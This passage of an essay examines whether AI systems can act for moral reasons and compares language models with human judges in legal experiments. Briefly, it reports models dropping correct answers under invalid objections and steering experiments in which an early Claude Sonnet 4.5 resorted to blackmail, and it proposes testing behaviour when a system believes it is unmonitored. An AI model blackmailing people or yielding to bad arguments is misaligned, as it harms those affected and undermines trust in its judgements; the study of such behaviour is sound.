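They accept that other considerations, such as a machine making far fewer mistakes, could outweigh this objection. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and selects a wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 150 more attacks on wrong targets.

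Real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, concern about reasons for acting would be grounds for preferring human troops only if the troops were ideal.

Premise 2 is doubtful too, at least for a weak sense of acting for a reason. Semler discusses Patrick Butlin's proposal that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons in a minimal way. These systems learn which situations follow from each action and use this to plan several steps ahead. What they have learned counts in favour of some actions, given their goals, and they select those actions because of it. This wouldn't satisfy Purves and colleagues, who require moral reasons.

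It is also unclear whether their argument shows a fault in the decision or only in the decider. Suppose an enemy soldier raises a white flag, and an autonomous weapon holds its fire because its camera detects the flag. The flag is a good reason not to shoot, and the weapon would have fired had it not detected one, so the right consideration led to the decision. If the weapon has no attitudes, it doesn't regard the flag as a reason, but the soldier is as safe as he would be if it did.

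The racist soldier seems worse partly because his hatred is evidence of what he would do in other cases. He might ignore the white flag if no officer were watching. A machine has no racial hatred, so the comparison gives us less reason to expect the same of it. Testers could check whether it respected white flags when nothing suggested it was being monitored. If it always did, the remaining objection would be to the machine rather than its decisions, because it would deserve no credit for sparing a man it didn't care about.

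Semler objects to delegating moral decisions to current AI systems even when they are accurate, because this turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. Anyone who agrees still has to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to keep the decision a moral action.

A landmine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues therefore accept that there is an objection to this mine that doesn't apply to an ordinary one, which kills whoever steps on it. They add that the smart mine's accuracy counts in its favour. But the objection can't be that the smart mine makes worse decisions than an ordinary mine, because an ordinary mine doesn't make decisions.

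### Moral zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and argues that algorithms resemble it in some respects, because they make decisions with moral consequences and feel nothing. Her main argument is:

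1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
2. Nobody can understand this without having felt pain or pleasure.
3. Algorithms have never felt anything.
4. Therefore, algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and so they are not moral agents.

Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's aching arms give a person a reason to help, but Véliz thinks they only trigger an instruction in the robot, which has no idea how aching arms feel and no desire to relieve them. She follows David Hume in holding that beliefs don't move anyone to act morally without feelings. On this view, if an AI feels nothing, its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one matters.

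Moor published a classification in 2009 that separates machines that can identify ethical problems and work out solutions from agents that also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz's view conflicts with this classification because she thinks nothing could identify ethical problems and work out solutions without also having those three attributes.

She admits that she can't prove premise 3, but she says she can't prove that rocks aren't sentient either, and that anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient should provide the evidence. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what pain is like.

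Véliz considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is enough to be one. She replies that a program would follow proxies for morality. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, and it would then not vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but others would be needed later. This reply assumes that morality can't be codified, so it has the same problem with systems that learn from examples. It also doesn't apply to a true moral zombie, which would vaccinate children because by definition it behaves as a person would.

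Her more important reply is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who built and used them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful about what we call them. But companies could misuse the label even if an algorithm really had moral judgement, so the risk of misuse isn't evidence that algorithms lack it. She also thinks punishing a robot would be only for show, because it values nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so they will need to interpret and respond to human blame. If that worked, blame could improve a robot's later decisions without hurting it.

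Another objection is that advanced AI systems will develop drives, such as a drive to protect themselves, and that moral motivation might develop in a similar way. Véliz answers that these systems would have "drives" only in a manner of speaking, because an agent can change what it does in response to a reason only if it can *feel* the reason's pull. This answer mostly restates her view that motivation requires feeling.

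Finally, Véliz answers the objection that algorithms aren't moral agents only because they aren't intelligent enough yet. She argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a highly intelligent machine might not care about anyone's welfare. She adds that if a chess program could act differently from how it was programmed, and it morally objected to playing chess, it could at least shut itself down. She is probably right that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but that doesn't show that good values require feeling.

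Some of her evidence is also out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it one way or another. People now argue with language models in ordinary sentences, and the models often change their answers, though not always for good reasons. In a 2023 study that Semler describes, models abandoned correct answers when users objected with invalid arguments.

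### Knowing about pain without feeling it

Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) is the most direct reply to Véliz. She imagines builders who give a robot every ability a moral agent needs but cannot make it conscious. She argues that the robot could still have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

The concept of pain is the hardest case for her, because pain is a feeling. She distinguishes knowing what pain is like from knowing about it as something that happens to others. The robot could know how pain changes what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is normally wrong. She thinks this knowledge is enough for the robot to know what it owes people. She compares the robot to someone blind from birth, who can't see red but can still have the concept of red and learn how colours affect people's moods.

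She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short route, where he would injure a bystander, or a longer one, where he would injure nobody. He has to notice that someone could get hurt, count this against the short route, and be able to change his route because of it. None of these abilities obviously requires experience. People often use their feelings to notice that others are in pain, but someone could also tell Aleks about the bystander.

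Semler points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people always act for their own pleasure. If a person can help a stranger because it is right, without expecting to feel good about it, then a pleasant feeling isn't what makes the act moral. If a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, a robot could have a desire for others to do well. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, because satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

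Semler's weakest examples involve people and animals whose experiences differ from ours. She says we understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But everyone who understands this has suffered in some way, so Véliz could reply that their own pain taught them what suffering is. Semler admits that her examples involve conscious people and that her claim about entirely unconscious agents is partly speculative.

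She then asks why a little experience should make such a difference. Having felt sad doesn't make someone understand depression, and a person with depression might object to the claim that it does. If a burnt finger is supposed to help an agent understand depression, exile and betrayal, most of that understanding must come from other sources, such as listening to people and reasoning about what they say. Véliz would have to explain why this other knowledge doesn't count unless the agent has also felt pain.

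This is a strong challenge, but a decision-maker that had never felt anything might still make mistakes that others wouldn't. It would have to judge how badly something hurt from what people said and did. If a grant claimant described a death in the family in one flat sentence, a caseworker who had lost a parent might realise how much the death had affected the claimant. A system that had learned from thousands of accounts of grief might infer this too, but one that took the sentence at face value would not. The difference would appear in their decisions, and people could test for it.

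Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, also leaves experience out of the requirements, but for a more limited purpose. He asks when we could say that an AI system has its own ethics, and not only the ethics its designers gave it. He proposes that the system must work out which moral principles to follow, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. He describes these three conditions as functions, and leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility also requires consciousness.

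Lu thinks current language models fail all three conditions. To show what meeting them might look like, he compares two game-playing programs. People attributed Deep Blue's chess victories to its vast search and the rules humans had given it. But AlphaGo, the Go program, found strategies that professionals began to study and copy, and many people credited it with insight. Lu suggests that we could similarly credit a system with its own ethics if it handled new moral cases in original ways and people learned from it.

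Moral judgement differs from Go, which has a clear standard for winning. People could recognise AlphaGo's strange moves as good because it won. No such result would show that a system's strange moral conclusions were good, so people would have to judge its reasons. Meeting Lu's conditions also wouldn't guarantee good conclusions. A system could conclude for itself that only productive people deserve help, revise this view until it was consistent, and refuse grants on that basis. Claimants would be better off with a system that merely copied decent principles from its designers.

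### Psychopaths and a patient without emotions

Studies of psychopaths, the usual example, might show whether people can make moral judgements without much feeling. According to Véliz, psychopaths can be highly intelligent, but they show no genuine remorse or sympathy for their victims. They can report what other people consider wrong without sharing that conviction. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

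Critics might use psychopaths as a counterexample to Véliz's view, since psychopaths can feel pain. She replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions such as guilt may be necessary too. She also mentions research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous. This is only a correlation, and the same underlying cause could make someone both callous and insensitive to pain.

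Researchers disagree about what psychopaths lack. Purves and colleagues assume that psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, but acknowledge that the evidence also supports the view that they recognise what is wrong and aren't moved by it. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may have trouble governing themselves by reasons of any kind.

If psychopaths know right from wrong, people can judge morally without much feeling for others, and such feeling matters more for acting on a judgement than for making it. This would be moderately good news for automated decisions, because a psychopath's indifference is dangerous mainly when he wants something that harms others, and a machine need not share his wants. If psychopaths don't know right from wrong, feeling may be necessary for moral judgement in humans, but a machine might still learn about morality in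 another way.

One test of moral knowledge is whether someone can distinguish moral rules from conventions. Breaking a promise is morally wrong, whereas offering your left hand for a handshake only goes against custom. Semler thinks anyone with moral concepts must at least be able to draw this distinction. But she notes in her thesis that a chatbot could sort such examples correctly when asked and still overlook a broken promise that came up in conversation. The same could be true of a person who knows which answers a psychologist expects, so even a perfect score does not prove moral knowledge.

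Philosophers cite autistic people as evidence both for and against the view that moral agency requires empathy. Jeanette Kennett argues that autistic people lack empathy but still think carefully about right and wrong, so moral agency doesn't require it. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. She argues that psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, while autistic people are the reverse, and concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Kennett and Aaltola describe autistic people in nearly opposite ways, so they can't both be right about what the example shows.

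Damasio's patient Elliot is more informative in one respect, because he reasoned very well about moral questions despite his flat emotions. Evidently a person doesn't need strong emotions at the time to answer such questions well. But Elliot had lived with normal emotions for about three decades, and he may have learned what matters to people during those years and remembered it. His case therefore can't show that someone who had never felt anything could have learned the same things.

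Psychopaths and Elliot have all had experiences, so none of them is a moral zombie. Evidence from them bears on how much emotion people need, and for which part of a decision, but it can't test Véliz's claim that an agent needs to have felt *something*.

### Understanding why something is wrong

The philosopher Alison Hills gives an account of moral understanding that makes it easier to test. It concerns understanding why something is right or wrong, and Semler reports the six abilities Hills considers necessary. Suppose it is wrong to refuse the claimant whose friends paid for her aunt's funeral, because that money is no longer available to live on. Someone who understands why can:

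1. follow another person's explanation of why the refusal is wrong,
2. explain it in her own words,
3. conclude that the refusal is wrong when told where the money went,
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as money collected to repair a burnt house,
5. give the right explanation when told that the refusal is wrong,
6. give the right explanation in the similar case.

A caseworker might lack most of these abilities and still make the right decision. Suppose a colleague with excellent judgement tells her to approve the funeral claim, and she does. She now knows that refusing it would be wrong, if we can learn such things from people we have good reason to trust. But she may not be able to say why, and she may refuse the claimant with the burnt house the next day. She could ask her colleague again, but only if she realised the case was difficult.

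Relying on advice also affects the caseworker's reason for acting. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz cites, holds that people deserve moral praise only when they act for the reasons that make the action right. The caseworker approved the claim because her colleague told her to, which is a sensible reason but not what makes approval right. An official who follows correct advice from a computer is in the same position, and will have the same trouble when the computer gives bad advice or none.

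Paulina Sliwa has a less demanding view. She thinks moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, and that people sometimes know an action is wrong without being able to explain why. On this view, a caseworker who could reliably recognise wrongful refusals would understand them even if she couldn't put her reasons into words. Sliwa is right that someone can have good judgement without being articulate. But if the caseworker had to learn the answer from someone else every time, it would be odd to say she understood why these refusals were wrong.

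Hills describes the six abilities without mentioning experience, which is why Semler thinks a machine could have them. Véliz could reply that a machine might acquire all six and still not know what the claimant is going through. That seems true, but if the machine had all six abilities, its lack of this knowledge would not explain why it would decide her claim less well.

### Testing for more than the right answer

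Moral tests of language models have often rewarded correct or impressive answers without showing what produced them. Semler reviews several from 2023 and 2024. Microsoft researchers gave models a test that presents a moral dilemma and asks which considerations matter most, and they compared GPT-4's performance to that of graduate students. In another study, people rated ChatGPT's moral judgements as higher in quality than other people's. In a third, models' answers to tasks from moral psychology were often highly correlated with people's, but further analysis found systematic differences.

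Semler concluded that the models didn't understand morality, partly because their training data could have contained similar dilemmas with sample answers, and because a model that lists good considerations hasn't necessarily used them to reach its answer. She also relied on failures at long multiplication, chess and multi-step reasoning, which are poor evidence about today's much stronger models.

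Another of her arguments applies however capable a model is. Developers had people rank ChatGPT's answers and trained it to produce answers that people would rank highly. If the people had preferred sexist answers, it would have learned to give them. She compares it to a man who rightly keeps a sexist joke to himself, but does so because the women in the room would stop talking to him and not because sexism is wrong.

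The comparison is apt, but knowing how developers train a model isn't enough to tell what it has learned. Children also learn morality partly through praise and scolding, and many of them grow up to care about more than praise. Semler replies that children learn to reflect critically on moral principles, and doubts that systems trained this way can do the same. Finding out whether a particular model can would require testing it.

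A useful test would change one thing at a time. Suppose a grant system has to decide 100 claims, of which 90 deserve approval. A program that approves everyone will be right 90% of the time without responding to anything. But if testers rewrite each claim so that the right answer is reversed, and count only the pairs in which the program gets both versions right, its score falls to zero. They could also make changes that shouldn't affect the decision:

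| What the tester changes | What a responsive system should do |
|---|---|
| The deposits come from a regular employer instead of mourners | Change its decision |
| The claimant writes rudely instead of politely | Keep its decision |
| An official objects with an invalid argument | Keep its decision |
| An official points out an invoice that the system missed | Reconsider |

The 2026 blackmail experiments on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to one part of such a test. Strengthening the "desperate" direction changed what the model did, although nothing about the people involved had changed. Something other than the moral considerations was therefore affecting its choice, whatever it could have said about why blackmail is wrong. The Potemkin experiments of 2025 found a similar gap between knowing concepts outside ethics and applying them.

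Even a system that passed every test in the table might only be predicting what people would approve of, because people usually approve of the right decision. To tell whether it is, testers need cases where the right decision is not the one people would approve of. The man with the sexist joke would reveal his motive in a room without women. Testers could similarly tell a grant system that its supervisors prefer refusals and never read the files, and then give it the funeral claim. If it approved the claim and explained that the money had gone on a burial, it would be hard to maintain that it was only choosing what its supervisors would approve of. The method works only where the testers know which decision is right, and they would be much less sure of that for a claimant whose friends had sent her the money for a holiday.

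## Human and AI judges compared on the same cases

Legal researchers have tested what influences judges' decisions by changing single facts in a case, such as how likeable the defendant was. Other researchers later gave the same cases to language models. Judging is therefore one of the few areas where we can measure how much sympathy affects a decision, and compare people who respond to it with systems that apparently don't.

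### An appeal in a war-crimes case

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 32 US federal judges to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge spent 55 minutes on the case, which was real apart from some changes for the experiment. The briefs focused on one easily understood point of law.

The case had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal bearing on the appeal. An earlier decision, or precedent, either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned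 what the defendant was like.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also had results from students who had decided the same case:

| Decider | Effect of the precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | None detected | Clear |
| Students | Clear | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was a formalist, meaning that it decided by the stated rules alone. They then tried to make it decide more like the judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the model Claude drafted and they edited, they describe asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

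The contrast with the judges is less certain than it looks in the table, because there were so few of them. Suppose 16 judges saw each defendant, and 14 upheld the ruling against one but only 7 against the other. The gap would be 44 percentage points, but with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 73 points. Sympathy probably mattered. But an experiment of this size could easily have missed a 20-point effect from the precedent, so we can't conclude that the judges ignored it.

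The precedent was also weak, and a good lawyer may give such a precedent little weight, so GPT-4o's strong reaction to it wasn't necessarily better legal reasoning. The judges' reaction to the defendant is easier to criticise, at least by the law's own standards, because the researchers had chosen facts that shouldn't have mattered.

### A car accident and a choice of law

In a second experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, and the choice could determine whether damages were capped. Some judges had to follow a fixed rule that selects the law of the place of the accident. Others had to apply a vaguer standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers also varied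 whether the injured plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

This time Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct answer every time. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner said the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, whereas the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

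It would be easy to imagine that the judges were guessing, but a strong preference could produce the same score. Suppose that 80% of judges award full compensation whatever the law says, and that the law requires a cap in half the cases. The judges will then be legally correct in 80% of the cases without a cap and 20% of the cases with one:

(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 50%

A coin would do equally well, but these judges aren't tossing one. They mostly think that injured people should be paid in full.

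Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that some might not be. A standard gives judges discretion, which they may use to reach a result that a simple reading wouldn't support. That explanation is weaker for judges who had to apply the fixed rule. Since sympathy had no detectable effect, the judges' departures can't be evidence that compassion for a particular person improves decisions. If the judges were pursuing justice, they were applying a general view about compensation, which someone could write into a statute or a program.

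### Following the law or following justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that models can do more than follow rules, despite what the failed prompts might suggest. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges, on short written cases in which a rule conflicted with justice. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

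When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when instructed to decide by what was just, they disregarded the law, whereas people balanced the two. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people.

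These models could evidently depart from a rule, but they seem to have been bad at giving it weight without treating it as absolute. A caseworker does this when she accepts a form that arrives a day late because of a funeral but won't extend the deadline by a year. The summary of Posner and Saran's first study suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, but Katz and Zamir's results would be explained just as well if the models were closely following their instructions. Newer models have since surpassed the three that Katz and Zamir tested, and their 50,000 decisions, which include some made by people, are evidence about only those three models.

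Posner has another explanation for the models' formalism, which he calls the paradox of the official story. Judges explain their decisions in published opinions, and models learn law largely from such texts. If judges are influenced by sympathy but leave it out of their opinions, a model will learn how judges *say* they decide. The war-crimes experiment supports the claim that judges leave out such influences, since their reasons omitted the defendant's character. On this account, the formalism comes from the models' training texts rather than from a lack of feeling, and better records of what influences judges might change it.

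None of these experiments measured the models' internal states. At least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has internal states that work like emotions and affect its choices in some tasks. A model might strongly represent a defendant's misery and still treat it as irrelevant to the appeal. The experiments also can't show whether a human judge's leniency comes from feeling. She may go easier on a sympathetic defendant because she pities him, or because she calmly concludes that he is less to blame.

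### Sentences, verdicts and an exam

Judges have more freedom in sentencing than in an appeal on a point of law. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the paper treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

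Consistency is valuable to defendants, whose time in prison shouldn't depend on which judge they get. But a judge or program can give sentences close to the average without judging well. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years in the same case. The average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that gives everyone 9 years without reading the file differs from it by only 1 year.

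A model can beat the judges on this measure and still be further from a plausible correct sentence, although the paper argues otherwise. If the right sentence were 4 years, the five judges would be wrong by 4 years on average and the program by 5. Researchers could learn more from a larger set of cases that differ in known ways, since a good sentencer has to give different sentences where the differences matter.

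Models also do worse when they have to produce the whole decision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on Poland's exam for members of its National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case study. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model, Bielik, did satisfactorily on the questions, but none passed the written part. They cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued poorly. When the researchers used models to mark the papers, the marks often differed from the official examiners'.

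All three are 2025 models, so their failure isn't good evidence of what current models can do. It does show why the perfect scores in the car-accident case need careful reading. In that case, the researchers had already narrowed the dispute to one question with two possible answers. A member of the Polish chamber also has to find the relevant provisions, check whether the appeal arrived in time and build a coherent argument.

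Models' verdicts can also depend on who the defendant is. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people, and were more consistent. But both models and people were biased against White defendants. Models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, while the timing hardly affected people's judgments. So a model that isn't swayed by sympathy when deciding an appeal may still be influenced by race when deciding what happened.

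### What a simulation leaves out

Nobody went to prison or lost money because of these decisions. A judge who knows this may take more risks than she would in court, or put less effort into a technical question. An experiment with one decider and one file also leaves out the institutional setting of a court. The judge has no clerk to check the law, no colleagues to argue with, and no higher court to review her decision. Posner considers this setting a serious obstacle to replacing judges, because courts respond to one another and to political and social pressure.

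Working from a written file also limits what sympathy can do. In a courtroom, a judge may notice that a defendant doesn't understand the charge and ask more questions. In an experiment, she can react only to facts that the researchers wrote down and already classified as irrelevant. Sympathy can push her away from the legal answer but can't help her discover anything, so the war-crimes experiment could detect the harm it does but had almost no way to detect a benefit.

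Models may have an advantage over the judges because Spamann and Klöhn published their study in 2016, and legal scholarship in the models' training data could discuss it. This possibility is hard to rule out. A new case would avoid the problem, but researchers would have to persuade another group of busy judges to decide it.

### Feelings about the case and feelings from elsewhere

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Volokh cites a 2015 study by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie as evidence that judges' emotional reactions to litigants often materially influence their decisions, even in ways the law doesn't authorise. Whether this is bad depends partly on what the judge is reacting to.

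Suppose a judge's football team loses on Saturday, and on Monday she gives a boy 60 days in detention instead of 45 because she is still annoyed. Few people would defend this decision. Her annoyance has nothing to do with what the boy did, so it only adds noise to her decisions. A formula or program has a clear advantage here because football results don't affect its decisions.

Now suppose she is lenient because the boy stole food for his younger sister. Unlike her annoyance about football, her pity carries information about the case, because it would disappear if she learned that he had sold the food.

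But an emotion can respond to the wrong part of a case. Volokh mentions judges' unconscious prejudices in favour of people who are tall, charismatic or good-looking. A judge may warm to a handsome defendant, but that feeling gives her no reason to think his looks should affect the result.

Whether a defendant's personal circumstances should affect a decision depends on the legal question. His devotion to his family doesn't change what a precedent means, so it shouldn't decide an appeal about the precedent. It could properly shorten his sentence, though, if the law lets the judge consider his character. GPT-4o was legally correct to ignore such facts in the war-crimes appeal, but ignoring them would be a fault in a sentencing system that the law required to consider them.

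### Whether sympathy improves a judgment

The argument for following the rule is mainly about fairness to other people. If a judge bends the cap on damages for a plaintiff she likes, the defendant has to pay more than the law allows. And if she bends a rule for everyone who moves her, she will favor people who tell their stories well. Two men may have committed the same crime after equally miserable childhoods, but only one may have a lawyer who can describe his childhood well. Volokh therefore counts sympathy for legally irrelevant life stories among the human prejudices that an AI judge could help courts avoid.

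Posner and Saran, quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025), argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than them too. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" when he made the same point in his lecture.

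GPT-4o's resemblance to students doesn't show that it judged worse, because that would require showing that its decision in *this* case was worse. Students may be unfit to judge because they can't run a trial or tell when a witness is lying. They could still be right to follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's personality, perhaps because their teachers have recently told them to.

The more general point about rules is better. Legislators can't foresee every case, so a rule will sometimes produce a result that defeats its own purpose. Equity means correcting the rule in such cases. A caseworker practises equity when she excludes funeral collections from income, because the grant's income test is meant to identify who can support themselves.

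Equity doesn't obviously need feeling. The caseworker can justify her exception by the purpose of the rule, and a system that understood the purpose could do the same. Pity may still make her look twice at the file, but she can test her exception by imagining a claimant she dislikes, such as a rude man with a criminal record whose friends also paid for a funeral. She is correcting the rule if she would make the same exception for him, and doing the first claimant a favour if she wouldn't.

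By this standard, the war-crimes decisions don't look much like equity. The judges treated the two defendants differently, but none of them cited the difference between the defendants as a reason. They may have had a good reason and thought it didn't belong in an opinion. But when a judge won't give written reasons for departing from a rule, the other side has nothing to answer, and the decision can't guide later cases.

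Mercy is harder to replace with a better rule. A judge who shows mercy accepts that a punishment is deserved but imposes less of it, for instance because the prisoner is dying. Lawmakers could require early release for every prisoner with six months to live, and a program could apply that rule. Dying prisoners would then have a right to release, and the judge would no longer be showing mercy by granting it. Lawmakers would not foresee every case that called for leniency, so someone would still need the power to be lenient.

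Volokh argues that we should want compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges. If experienced people compared decisions without knowing who had made them, and found a machine's the most compassionate, he thinks it wouldn't matter whether the machine felt compassion. He seems to be right about the length of a sentence, since the dying man gets home whether or not the judge felt anything. But the experiments cast doubt on whether current models would produce such judgments reliably. Katz and Zamir's models swung from ignoring justice to ignoring the law, and a merciful judge has to consider both, or she will release everyone with a sad story.

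Posner doesn't think the experiments settle which kind of judge is better. The first paper says the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in the philosophy of law, but he and Saran doubt that there are many cases where strictly applying the rules is desirable.

### Judging by persuasion

Researchers can't simply count errors if experts disagree about whether a departure from the rule is an error. Volokh instead proposes having a computer and, say, ten average human judges decide the same cases and write opinions. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing which came from the computer. The computer would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did. Volokh calls this a Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

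Each panel member would only have to say whether the opinion had convinced them, by logic, policy or compassion, that the result was right, so the panel wouldn't need to agree on a theory of correct judging. Volokh limits the test to questions of law and its application. For disputed facts, he would use cases in which the truth is known, so the panel could check whether the computer had chosen the right witness's account.

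He also describes how such a judge might work. The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each one was, and choose the highest:

decision = the result r for which P(best opinion for r) is greatest

where P is the estimated chance of persuading the panel. Such an opinion wouldn't report why the program chose the result, except in the sense that the result was the easiest to defend. Volokh accepts this. He says that human judges often don't know why they believed a witness either, and that they too look for explanations that will persuade. This weakens another of Posner's objections to AI judges, that the reasons they give may not be what moved them. The same was apparently true of the judges in the war-crimes case.

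However, a program could pass this test through skilled writing rather than good judgment. Suppose it can persuade 80% of the panel to uphold a ruling and 78% to overturn it. It would choose to uphold and pass easily, but most of the panel would have been just as satisfied with the opposite result, so its success would be little evidence that it chose correctly. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting clever advocates, and that it makes no sense to tell someone "You keep persuading me" and still call them a bad judge, but it does make sense if you have only heard one side. Showing the panel the best opinion for each result would be a fairer test, and would show how many of the program's choices were close.

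The panel would also see only the reasons judges are willing to write down. Federal judges in the war-crimes case were influenced by the defendant but justified their decisions with precedent and policy. A panel of such judges might find a formalist opinion fully persuasive even if they would have decided the case differently. The test could therefore favour formalism even if most of the panel thought, on reflection, that judges should sometimes depart from the rules. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, also argues that the text is not enough, because an AI system can sound like a judge at every stage but judging involves more than that.

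### Rules that need a judgment to apply

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, deny that a formalist system follows the law neutrally, an assumption that both sides of this argument tend to share. They criticise judges and scholars who hope to reduce the role of the judge's own choices by using language models as evidence of what ordinary people take legal words to mean. In an example from Posner's lecture, a federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

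Pruss and Allen argue that applying a legal term always involves a judgment about what ought to happen. Even if a model correctly reported that 70% of people would call the trampoline "landscaping", someone would have to decide whether 70% was enough, and whether an unclear policy should count against the company that wrote it. Someone also has to choose the model and word the question. They add that a crowd's use of language has no democratic authority to settle what the law means.

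Their argument counts against treating consistency as neutrality, but it doesn't show that a model would choose a worse meaning than a judge, who has to make the same choices. The car-accident case had an answer that the researchers could mark as correct, but the South African grant cases depend on the disputed meaning of "income". A model that applied the state's definition to every claim would be consistent, and it would always refuse the claimant with the funeral money.

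## Whether people are owed a decision by someone who can understand them

Suppose the South African grant software refuses a man who has hidden a good salary. The refusal is correct on any definition of "income", and a careful caseworker would have refused him too. He might still complain that nobody capable of understanding his situation looked at his claim. If he is right to complain, a decision can wrong the person it affects even when the outcome and the reasons behind it are good. Making the software more accurate would not address his complaint, because the decision was already correct.

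### Dignity and reciprocity

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. The first treats slaves, hurrying from patient to patient and prescribing by trial and error without listening or explaining. The second treats free citizens, and he learns from the patient and the patient's friends, explains the illness, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Someone could reasonably prefer the second doctor even if both prescribed the same medicine.

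Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace appeal judges, and concentrates on consistency because AI should do well at it. Human judges can be very inconsistent. In a study he mentions of the US asylum system, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although cases were assigned at random. Volokh and others conclude that we should look only at a judge's results. Tasioulas replies that people also have reasons to care how a result comes about. Someone choosing a life partner has reason to choose well, but also to choose for herself, even if her parents would choose better.

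In law, Tasioulas thinks the main reason is respect for rational autonomy, which is people's capacity to step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion. Clear, public and stable laws respect this capacity because people can take them into account when they plan. Officials then have to apply the laws they announced, or that planning is pointless. A program might produce decisions that match the law without being guided by it. Tasioulas asks whether a decider must have rational autonomy to respect it fully in others.

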